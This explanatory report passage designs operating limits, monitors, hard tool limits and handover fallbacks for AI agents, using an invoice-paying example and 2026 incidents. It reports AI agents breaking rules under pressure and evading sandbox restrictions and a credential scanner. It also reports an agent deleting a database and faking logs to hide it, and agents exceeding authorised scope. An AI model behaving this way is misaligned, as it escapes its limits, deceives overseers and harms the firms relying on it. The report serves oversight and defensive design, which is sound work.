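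They compared an unprotected agent with three alternatives. The first had the rules repeated prominently in its instructions. The second had to criticise its own plan before acting, which they call self-reflection. The third used what they call pressure isolation, which separates the planner, the part of the agent that makes decisions, from the part that deals with tools, so the planner doesn't see the urgent messages or the accumulated failed attempts.

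At each step of a task, the researchers calculated the share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed, then averaged these shares over all the steps. A score of 1 means the agent obeyed every applicable rule at every step.

| Model | Protection | Low pressure | High pressure | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | Repeated rules | 0.683 | 0.511 | 0.172 |
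| GPT-4o | Self-reflection | 0.709 | 0.529 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o | Pressure isolation | 0.707 | 0.561 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pressure isolation | 0.683 | 0.558 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated rules | 0.523 | 0.409 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-reflection | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | Pressure isolation | 0.401 | 0.354 | 0.047 |

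Isolation clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose drop in score from low to high pressure shrank by almost half. For GPT-4o, it raised the score under high pressure by only 0.016, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B had by far the smallest drop with isolation, but partly because isolation lowered its score at low pressure. Under high pressure, it obeyed more rules when the instructions repeated them than it did with isolation. A firm should therefore choose a protection based on the score under high pressure rather than the size of the drop.

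Self-reflection made GPT-4o slightly worse. Jiang and Tang think the model uses the extra reasoning to justify breaking the rule. In the Tokyo task, the agent acknowledged the ban on flying and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". On a 0-to-5 scale for rating such justifications, GPT-4o's average rose from 4.6 to 4.8 with self-reflection. This is weak evidence, because the rise is small and GPT-4o itself did the scoring.

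GPT-4o also reached its goal more often under pressure, in 69.0% of tasks compared with 60.9%. The researchers count a goal as reached even if the agent broke the rules to reach it. If a firm tracked only the number of invoices paid, its agent would appear to improve just as the agent began to skip approvals.

All of these scores are far too low for paying invoices. Even with isolation, GPT-4o broke about 44% of the applicable rules under high pressure, though the tasks were built to provoke violations. The scores also can't be converted into the share of tasks with a violation. If two rules apply at each of ten steps and an agent breaks only one, by booking the forbidden flight at the last step, it scores 0.95 even though the trip as a whole is a violation.

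For the invoice agent, isolation would give the planner the amount, due date and approval status in fixed fields. A separate program would handle failed requests and keep suppliers' threats away from the planner. This should reduce some pressure, since in the Tokyo case the agent refused properly when it reached the same dead end without urgent wording. But the planner still needs the due date to decide which invoice to handle first, so isolation can't remove the conflict between paying on time and waiting for approval. The program might also discard useful messages, such as a supplier's warning that its bank details have been stolen.

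Isolation also requires access to the agent's internal design. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that isolation may not be possible with a closed service that combines planning and acting in one system.

### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor estimates how much pressure the agent is under and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a limit. It may use the firm's records, the text the agent reads, or the agent's actions, such as repeated failed requests. In principle, it can detect, before the agent breaks a rule, pressure that due dates don't reveal.

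The difficulty is that high pressure is rare. Of the invoice firm's 100,000 tasks a month, 500 are at high pressure. Suppose a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500. It raises 400 true alarms and 4,975 false ones, so only about 7% of its 5,375 alarms are true. In general, if π is the share of tasks at high pressure, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other tasks that it wrongly flags, then

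share of alarms that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be true here, f would have to be about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the assumed rate. If a clerk spends five minutes on each alarm, 5,375 alarms take about 450 hours a month, or nearly three full-time jobs. Staff who find that 13 in 14 alarms are false may also stop reading them properly.

The detector still reduces violations if clerks take over every flagged task and commit none themselves. It misses 100 high-pressure tasks, so at a violation rate of 2%, violations at high pressure fall from 10 to about 2. The false alarms also remove about 0.7 of the 14 violations at lower pressure. The monthly total falls from 24 to about 15.3, just above the 15 that the firm was willing to tolerate. Excluding every high-pressure task would have brought it to 14.

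A slower second check could filter out false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, 360 true and about 498 false alarms remain, so 42% are true. The second check would also miss another 40 tasks, which adds about 0.8 violations. These figures assume that the second check is no more likely to err on the first check's false alarms than on other tasks. If both checks use the same language model and react to the same phrases, the second will dismiss far fewer false alarms.

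It is even worse for a monitor to share a weakness with the system it watches. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions because the cameras weren't picking out hazards on the road. The car relied on the same cameras to drive and to detect when visibility was too poor. Likewise, an email that misleads the invoice agent could mislead a monitor that reads it.

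Autopilot's steering-wheel check was a poor measure of attention, and it was also slow. For the 15 minutes before the California crash, the car gave the driver no warning, although his hands repeatedly left the wheel for more than ten seconds at a time. According to the NTSB, the software at the time allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first alert under some highway conditions. An agent can make a payment in a second or two, so the firm would have to hold each payment until the monitor had finished for an alarm to come before the harm.

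Even checking a plan before an agent acts may achieve little. Jiang and Tang had a verifier compare the agent's plan with the rules at that stage, and in preliminary tests the improvement was only 3.2%.

A fixed rule is better than a detector for any sign of pressure already in the firm's records. If the payment ledger lists an invoice as due today, software can act on the date without estimating anything. Monitors are then needed only for pressure that appears only in text or builds up during a run. Because they have fewer tasks to screen, the firm can tolerate more false alarms per task.

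### Hard limits on tools, spending and time

A hard limit is a rule enforced by software outside the model. For example, the invoice agent's payment tool could reject any payment unless there is a valid approval record, the due date is at least five days away, and an approver is on duty. The agent could not get an exception by arguing for one, because the tool would check only these three conditions.

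Ng and colleagues argue that the safety of agents should depend mainly on controls like these, and less on trained behaviour. A list of permitted tools works the same way even in situations the model's training didn't cover. They add that when an agent finds a gap in a written rule, the violation is visible and engineers can often fix the rule within hours, whereas a fault in what a model has learned may go unnoticed.

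For example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A freeze that exists only as an instruction is a warning that the agent can ignore. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have made the freeze a hard limit.

Their paper is a position statement, and its evidence is limited by its reliance on their own judgement. They collected 52 incidents involving AI and sorted each by the kind of control they thought could have prevented or reduced the harm. Their judgement is plausible for the Replit case and harder to check for others. Hard limits can also fail, as a disputed incident at Amazon Web Services shows. Reports blamed a 13-hour disruption on a coding agent called Kiro, while Amazon blamed misconfigured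 access controls. If Amazon is right, the intended limit was not actually in place. The invoice firm should try to break its own limits, and do so again whenever someone changes a permission.

A hard limit is safest when applied before the task begins. Software can sort each morning's invoices by the conditions in the envelope and give the agent only those it may handle. An agent that never receives an invoice due today has no reason to look for a way to pay it, whereas having a payment rejected adds to the pressure on the agent. The firm still needs to check the conditions again at payment, because they can change after the agent starts, for example if an approver goes home. It also has to run its pressure tests with these controls switched on, since an agent that is blocked from using the payment tool may try something it otherwise wouldn't.

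The $5,000 cap in the specimen applies to each payment. At low pressure the agent may handle 100 invoices before a clerk reviews its work, so it could pay out up to $500,000 between reviews without breaking the cap. A second limit, on the total paid between reviews, would prevent this. If the firm sets it at $50,000, the agent will stop for review sooner on a day of large invoices. The software should also add up payments by invoice, because otherwise the agent could pay a $9,000 invoice in two halves.

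Software outside the model has to track the run's length, failed requests and rejected payments, because an agent could lose count or find a reason to try once more. When one of these reaches its limit, the software ends the run, and the next run starts without the old failures in its context. The unpaid invoice shouldn't go straight back to the agent, though. Otherwise the agent can face the same approver who doesn't respond in run after run, and each run will appear to start at low pressure.

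Ng and colleagues also want software to reject an agent's claim to have finished a task unless there is evidence that others can check. For a payment, the software could itself fetch the bank's confirmation and the number of the approval record. This would catch an agent that reports a payment it never made. Of 12 publicly documented agent systems they examined, only 2 described such a requirement.

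The weaker measures are still useful alongside hard limits. If an instruction explains the five-day rule, the agent has guidance on what to do when the payment tool rejects an invoice, which should prevent some pointless attempts. A monitor can detect false statements to an approver, which no payment rule will catch. But the firm shouldn't rely on an instruction or a refusal to keep the agent inside its envelope unless it has measured how often each fails under the pressure in question.

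Staff who use the agent also shouldn't be able to switch off a hard limit. Drivers could easily reverse part of Tesla's recall remedy, and a limit that a busy clerk can remove with one click protects the firm little more than a written rule would.

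## Stopping safely at a limit and redrawing it after failures

An agent is often partway through a task when it reaches a limit. If software cuts off its tools then, a payment may have been sent but not recorded, and nobody may know that the work has stopped. An envelope therefore has to define a fallback, the safe state or handover that follows a limit. Carmakers had to solve this problem early because an automated car can't safely shut itself off in moving traffic.

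### How an automated car hands back control

An automated lane keeping system steers a car and controls its speed on a motorway without further help from the driver. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), such a system, unlike Autopilot, may start only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver must also be in the seat, belted and available to take over. If any of these conditions stops holding during the drive, the car must ask the driver to take control.

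A motorway exit is known in advance, so the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver never reacts. For roadworks or sudden bad weather, the car asks as soon as it detects them. It keeps driving in the meantime, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has still not responded after at least ten seconds, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre at once.

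During the manoeuvre the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car that waits ten seconds at speed v and then brakes at that rate travels 10v + v²/(2 × 4) metres before it stops. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, this is 361 + 163 = 524 metres, so the request has to come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

The regulation also counts a driver as available only if the car has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops when the request begins. Taking hold of the wheel doesn't end the automated driving until the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road.

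Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until someone restarts the engine. A recorder stores the time of each handover request, the reason for it and the software version in use.

### Pausing, undoing and handing over an agent's work

An agent is usually easier to stop than a car, because an unpaid invoice can wait until a clerk is available. The invoice firm can still use the distinctions used for cars between foreseeable limits, unforeseeable limits, and severe failures.

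| Situation | Automated car | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A limit known in advance | Asks the driver early enough to stop before it | Passes the invoice to a clerk a day before it crosses the five-day limit |
| A sudden limit | Asks at once and keeps driving | Finishes or cancels the current step, then waits for a clerk |
| Nobody takes over | Stops in the safest place it can reach | Leaves the invoice unpaid and alerts a manager |
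| Severe failure | May begin stopping at once | Loses all its tools at once |

The extra day in the first row matters because approvals take up to four days. A clerk who receives an invoice with five days left and opens it the next morning has no time to spare. Due dates and approvers' working hours are in the firm's records, which makes many of the limits predictable.

A pause suits problems that may clear up by themselves, such as an approver being out at lunch. But the invoice's due date gets closer while the agent waits, so each pause needs a time limit, after which the invoice goes to a clerk.

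Stopping an agent partway through an action can leave the firm's records wrong. Suppose that to pay an invoice, the agent sends the payment, marks the invoice as paid and then tells the supplier. If software stops it just after the payment, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and a clerk may pay it again. The firm can reduce this risk by allowing stops only between complete actions and by giving each invoice a unique payment reference, so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same reference. It can also have the agent finish all its checking and drafting before the step that is hardest to reverse.

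Some actions, such as an agent's email to a supplier, can't be undone even when the firm reacts quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to share its research results only on the company's internal chat but published them on a public site. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but by then other people in the same public contest had seen the method, and several record entries built on it.

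The agent should probably not clean up after itself. When another of the model's sessions got stuck, it tried to end every process it had permission to end, and only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI judged the incident to be of low severity, but it is still evidence against letting a blocked agent clean up. At the invoice firm, separate software could keep a list of completed steps, reverse those that are safe to reverse, and leave the rest to a person.

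A clerk who takes over an invoice from the agent sees a name and an amount but hasn't read the twelve emails before it, so the clerk has less to go on than a driver who looks up from a screen and can see the road. The firm's software should therefore give the clerk a short record of what the agent has paid or sent, which requests are unanswered, which limit stopped the work and how much time is left. The agent can add its own summary, labelled as unchecked because agents sometimes describe failed work as finished. The firm could also require the clerk to open the approval record before the payment button works, much like the car's attention check.

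All this takes staff time. If the firm hands its 500 high-pressure invoices a month to clerks and each takes ten minutes, the work comes to about 83 hours a month, or half a full-time job. The handovers will also bunch together at busy times, when clerks are least free to take them. If no clerk is free, the firm has to leave the invoice unpaid and accept a late fee.

In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, an agent whose plan is blocked has to write a new one. This works if another permitted route exists. If none does, the agent needs to be able to report that the task is impossible, and its managers need to accept the report. In PropensityBench, an agent that gave up received a more urgent message. A manager who responds to such a report by telling the agent to try harder is putting the same kind of pressure on a deployed system.

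### What happens when nobody answers an alarm

A car under Regulation 157 stops if the driver doesn't respond. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default that OpenAI has adopted for its own research. When monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

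The model can keep working during those 30 minutes. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, so about an hour could pass before anyone stops the work. An invoice agent that makes one payment a minute could make about 60 payments in that time, unless the limit on total payments stopped it sooner.

The right default also depends on whether anyone is there to answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when a monitor interrupts the company's model GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may get a request to review the action before the task continues. If a developer has built the model into other software, the task stops. Stopping is sensible there because such software may run at night with nobody watching.

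### Whether models use a permitted way out

A handover that the agent must start itself works only if the model chooses to hand over. *GAIN*, a benchmark on workplace norms, gives models that choice. Each scenario has a business goal and a rule that fits the situation badly. In one, a large customer will leave unless the company builds a custom feature, which its rules forbid. The model can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. *GAIN* then adds one of five kinds of pressure, such as a private instruction from an executive to keep the customer.

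GPT-5 escalated in 31.3% of cases without added pressure and in 54–72% with it, depending on the kind of pressure. GPT-4.1 also escalated more often than it broke the rule on its own authority. People with work experience answered the same questions and followed the rule in 71.8% of cases without pressure and in 42–52% with it. Under pressure, they escalated more often and also broke the rule more often.

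These results are consistent with the idea that giving a model a permitted way out reduces violations, but they don't establish it. Every question offered escalation, so nobody knows what GPT-5 would have done without that option, and it might have followed the rule just as often as it escalated. The model also gave up nothing by escalating, because it was answering a single question, with no history of failed attempts and no unfinished task to abandon. A better test would run a pressure scenario with and without a tool for handing the task to a person, and compare the violation rates.

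Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 made less use of the option to escalate, and deviated from the rule in 68–76% of cases even without added pressure. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, escalated 79.8% of cases, which would make it nearly useless as an invoice agent. Deviating was sometimes defensible, since the rules were deliberately imperfect and the human participants agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. But a firm can't assume that an agent will use an escalation option just because it has one.

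When an executive privately authorised an exception, GPT-4.1's response called for a formal decision from a superior. Gemma 3 went ahead, and its explanation cited the executive's message as a sign that the matter had already reached senior management. To close this gap, a firm's written envelope should name the people who can receive an escalation and the form their answer must take.

If the invoice agent escalated as often as GPT-5 did without pressure, clerks would receive 31,300 of its 100,000 invoices each month. Ordinary invoices involve far fewer dilemmas, so the real number should be much lower, but the firm has to measure it alongside the violation rate. A sudden rise in escalations may also indicate that pressure has increased.

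Being stopped can itself put pressure on a model. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that begin just after an automated reviewer has refused one of the model's actions. The model passes if it ends the task or finds a safer way to do it, and fails if it retries a similar command or tries to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, but doesn't give the number of trials. The invoice firm could copy the test by starting some runs with a rejected payment.

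### What voids a rating

A rating applies to the system the testers tested and the work they expected it to do. Some changes affect how the agent behaves, while others affect only how often it comes under pressure.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Violation rates at every level | All pressure tests |
| New tools, tool names or instructions | Violation rates in tasks that use them | Tests of those tasks |
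| New customers or suppliers | Share of tasks at each level | The exposure estimate, and tests of any new kind of pressure |
| Longer runs | Violation rates and exposure | Tests at the new length |
| Weaker monitoring or access controls | The harm a violation can do | Tests of the controls, and the choice of acceptable rate |
| An unexpected violation | Confidence that the tests cover real use | New tests based on the failure, then the affected limits |

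An increase in run length is easy to overlook because it requires no change to the software. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on, and that training them to remember better helped. When its model for long tasks was blocked, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

Under Regulation 157, a carmaker must notify the approval authority of every modification to an approved vehicle type. If the authority considers a modification unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, it can treat the change as a revision of the documents. If the change needs further tests, the approval must be extended. The authority can also demand a new approval.

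This is harder to copy for a language model, since few people would have guessed that renaming a tool could nearly quadruple Sonnet 4's violation rate. A firm could run a short set of tests after every change, even one that looks trivial, and repeat the full set whenever the results change. The short set would catch only large effects. After 300 runs without a violation, the firm can claim a violation rate below 1%, but its limit at middle pressure is 0.2%. It should run the full set right away for a new model version, and it should stay on a fixed version so that a supplier's update can't change the agent without warning.

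### Widening an envelope in small steps

Test pilots widen a new aircraft's envelope gradually. They start well inside the calculated limits, measure how the structure responds, and move to a higher speed only if the measurements match the predictions. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing in seconds. At each speed, engineers set the wing vibrating and time how long the vibration takes to die away. If that time keeps increasing as the aircraft flies faster, they can stop before reaching the speed at which the vibration would grow.

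Regulators used a similar approach for automated lane keeping, pairing a higher speed limit with a better fallback and better detection. The original regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) summarises amendments adopted in June 2022 that raised the cap to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes and minimum-risk manoeuvres. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which gives it a better chance of reaching the hard shoulder. Its sensors must also detect further ahead as the speed rises, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. Regulators at first allowed ordinary lane changes only for cars and light vans, and set a date for reviewing that restriction.

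The invoice firm could widen its envelope the same way, one condition at a time. To let the agent keep working after two unanswered requests instead of one, for example, it would first need 1,500 clean test runs at the new level. It could then let the agent prepare live payments in these cases while a clerk confirms each one, and remove the confirmation after 1,500 live invoices without a violation. If 1,000 such invoices arrive each month, the live stage takes six weeks. One violation raises the total to about 2,350 invoices, or roughly ten weeks.

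The flutter test depends on a trend that engineers can see before the wing fails. The sudden jumps in Ling and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents may not show one. Small steps therefore help less near the point where a task becomes impossible within the rules. The invoice firm should speed up its approvals before trying to move the deadline limit below the current approval time, however small the steps.

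Narrowing the envelope can be much faster. One forged approval is enough reason to withdraw the payment tool the same day, while the firm investigates whether such forgeries are rare or likely to recur.

### Pauses and restarts in 2026

AI companies restricted their own models several times in 2026 after failures or worrying test results. These decisions are the closest public examples of a developer withdrawing permission and then deciding what evidence would restore it, although they mostly concerned research and internal use, and the companies didn't call the restrictions operating envelopes.

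OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused that access after the model did things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, users told the model to post research results only internally, while a contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment and then published the results. In another case, it disguised a credential so that an automated scanner would not recognise it.

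OpenAI then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm.

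Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In July 2026, several weeks after the restart, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention.

This is a reasonable basis for a limited restart but a weak one for a rating. OpenAI published no violation rates, and it chose the replays from known failures. The model also doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so a session could pass without a violation even if the safeguards had no effect. Restoring access only to internal users, under continued monitoring, allowed for some of that uncertainty.

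In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately, resumed some under tighter controls, and kept the rest on hold pending changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer.

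Part of the problem was that OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After later tests, OpenAI believed the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, a model could have passed a test with those safeguards and still been unsafe in a research cluster without them. A rating therefore has to list the controls that were running during the test, and it does not apply where they are missing.

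Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI estimates this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments.

On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework for cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without proof that the model was dangerous, just as an operating envelope excludes untested conditions without proof that they are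 unsafe.

This restriction was based on Astra's capabilities rather than how often it broke rules. A more capable model can do more harm with each violation, so the acceptable violation rate falls even if the measured rate stays the same. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from very hard security tasks placed next to tempting targets that the model had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions and widen access later, which is a form of stepwise expansion.

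Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks for its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had singled out staying within scope as one of Astra's strengths. A new version evidently needs its own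 rating, even when it comes from the same company and has nearly the same name.

No company in these cases published a violation rate that the model had to meet before work could resume. A standard like "confident in additional safeguards" leaves the decision to people who are already waiting to restart. The invoice firm can avoid this by writing its conditions before anything goes wrong. After a forged approval, for example, the agent might lose its payment tool until it completes 1,500 clean runs at the rated level, including some with variations on the failure that the engineers who fixed it had never seen. It would then return to low-pressure invoices only, with a clerk confirming every payment.

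## How commercial demand wears limits down

Limits set in advance only help while people keep to them, and every limit inconveniences someone. At the invoice firm, a clerk spends about ten minutes on each invoice the agent may not pay, and the agent would probably have handled most of them without trouble. Staff and managers therefore have a constant reason to widen the envelope a little, and they rarely see a reason not to. Safety researchers studied this gradual loosening in shipping, spaceflight and the military long before AI agents existed.

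### Why work moves towards its limits

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as having three boundaries: financial failure, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

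Workers notice cost and effort every day, but they may not see the safety boundary until they cross it. Several layers of defence can make it harder to see, because nothing visible happens when one lapses. At the invoice firm, a clerk's review and the payment software both guard against unapproved payments. If the clerks stop opening the approval records, payments still go out correctly as long as the agent behaves correctly and the software works.

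One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Truck companies sent overweight loads, passenger managers allowed excess numbers, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to do its own job efficiently, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen argues that if nobody had made the mistake that triggered an accident like this, another mistake would very likely have triggered one later.

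*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a computer simulation. The result shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes are enough to cause drift, but not that they cause it in a particular firm.

Practice can also drift slowly away from a written rule that stays the same. Snook calls this practical drift in *Friendly Fire*. He developed the idea to explain how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Nearly two years of investigations found no single culprit.

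ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift*, an article for safety managers, predicts the same thing in routine work when a procedure seems senseless or hinders productivity. An approver who has opened 400 approval records and found nothing wrong may well think opening the next one is senseless. But not every departure from a rule is a step towards an accident. Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow instructions exactly, which is why "working to rule" is a form of strike.

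### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hond (2025) recounts in the Columbia Magazine article *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned in the hours before the launch that cold weather endangered the rockets' rubber O-ring seals. They advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was much colder. NASA's managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the launch went ahead.

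NASA had known for years that the seals were not working as designed. After each sign of trouble, engineers reviewed the evidence, made a repair or accepted the risk, and cleared the next flight. According to Columbia Magazine, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original standard, so they did not notice how far the standard had slipped.

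The engineers knew that the seals could suffer damage. They did not know what would happen below 53°F, because no shuttle had launched in such cold. A launch at 50°F might have gone well. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that launching was unsafe. The managers treated the missing data as a weakness in the engineers' case, whereas under an operating envelope it would have been the reason to wait.

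The wording of the limit also weakened. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, describes how a ban on launching below 53°F became the statement that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". He attributes the change to NASA's strong faith in the backup seals. The later wording may be true, but it sets no minimum temperature for launch. A firm does something similar when it replaces "at least five days left" with "take extra care with urgent invoices".

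Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concludes after about ten years of research that engineers and managers had together come to see the evidence of trouble as normal. She disputes the common account that managers knowingly overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule, though she doesn't deny the pressure of the schedule. She told Times Higher Education that actions she had thought were violations turned out to be fully consistent with NASA's rules. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, lists two further causes she identified: knowledge scattered among groups that didn't share it, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

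If Vaughan is right, NASA could have enforced every rule and still launched, because the reviews had changed the standard. Stricter enforcement might have been enough to prevent the accident if managers had knowingly broken a rule. In a later preface to her book, Vaughan finds a similar decision process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### How a two-hour limit becomes three

Suppose a firm has tested an agent on unsupervised runs of up to two hours and sets the limit at two hours. Staff complain that runs often stop just before the work is finished, so the firm raises the limit by 5% every quarter without running another test. Each increase adds only six to eight minutes, but after eight quarters the limit is about 2 hours 57 minutes (2 × 1.05⁸ hours).

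If the firm had applied aviation's safety factor of 1.5, it would have treated three hours as the point of likely failure. It has now used nearly all of that margin and will pass three hours next quarter. Even this comparison is too generous to the firm, because aircraft makers test their margin on a real airframe, while the firm only assumed it had one and has never tested its agent beyond two hours.

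The firm may count two years of live use as a kind of test, but most of those runs had shorter time limits. Suppose the firm accepts violations in 0.2% of runs, and the agent has completed 200 runs a quarter with no known violation. By the 3/p rule, all 1,600 clean runs together would support a rate just below 0.2%. Only the last 200 could run for 2 hours 57 minutes, and those support only a rate below 1.5%. If the true rate had risen to 0.5%, the firm would still have a 37% chance of seeing no violations in a quarter. These figures also assume that somebody would have noticed any violation.

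At each quarterly review, managers compare the proposed limit with the previous one, so the increase looks tiny. The firm can prevent this by always showing the tested value next to the current one. A 5% increase is harder to approve when managers can see that it would raise the limit to 2 hours 57 minutes and that the system was tested for only 2 hours.

### More freedom for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Each user chose a setting that the product offers, so no one raised a limit. But the overall shift resembles drift, because no one decided that two in five sessions should run without approvals.

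Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, because they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). They were therefore watching the work, but this is weak evidence that they would notice a broken rule.

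Some of the extra freedom may be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, rather than becoming so with experience. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, so growth in autonomy isn't inevitable.

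Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true of their ability to finish tasks, but an operating envelope depends on how often models break rules under pressure, which a success rate doesn't measure.

Approvals can also become a formality. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate may be appropriate if nearly all the requests are harmless. To find out, a firm would need to know how often users approve harmful ones.

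### Code review under a doubling target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

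| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Given the shares in the table, this means that pull requests without any human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

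Most of the decline in human review looks like drift. The company set a target for output but none for review, and the study describes no general decision to reduce human review. The AI reviews could have added a defence, but they partly replaced the human ones. Rasmussen warns of this when he argues that people adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up. The exception came late in the study, when the company openly decided to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

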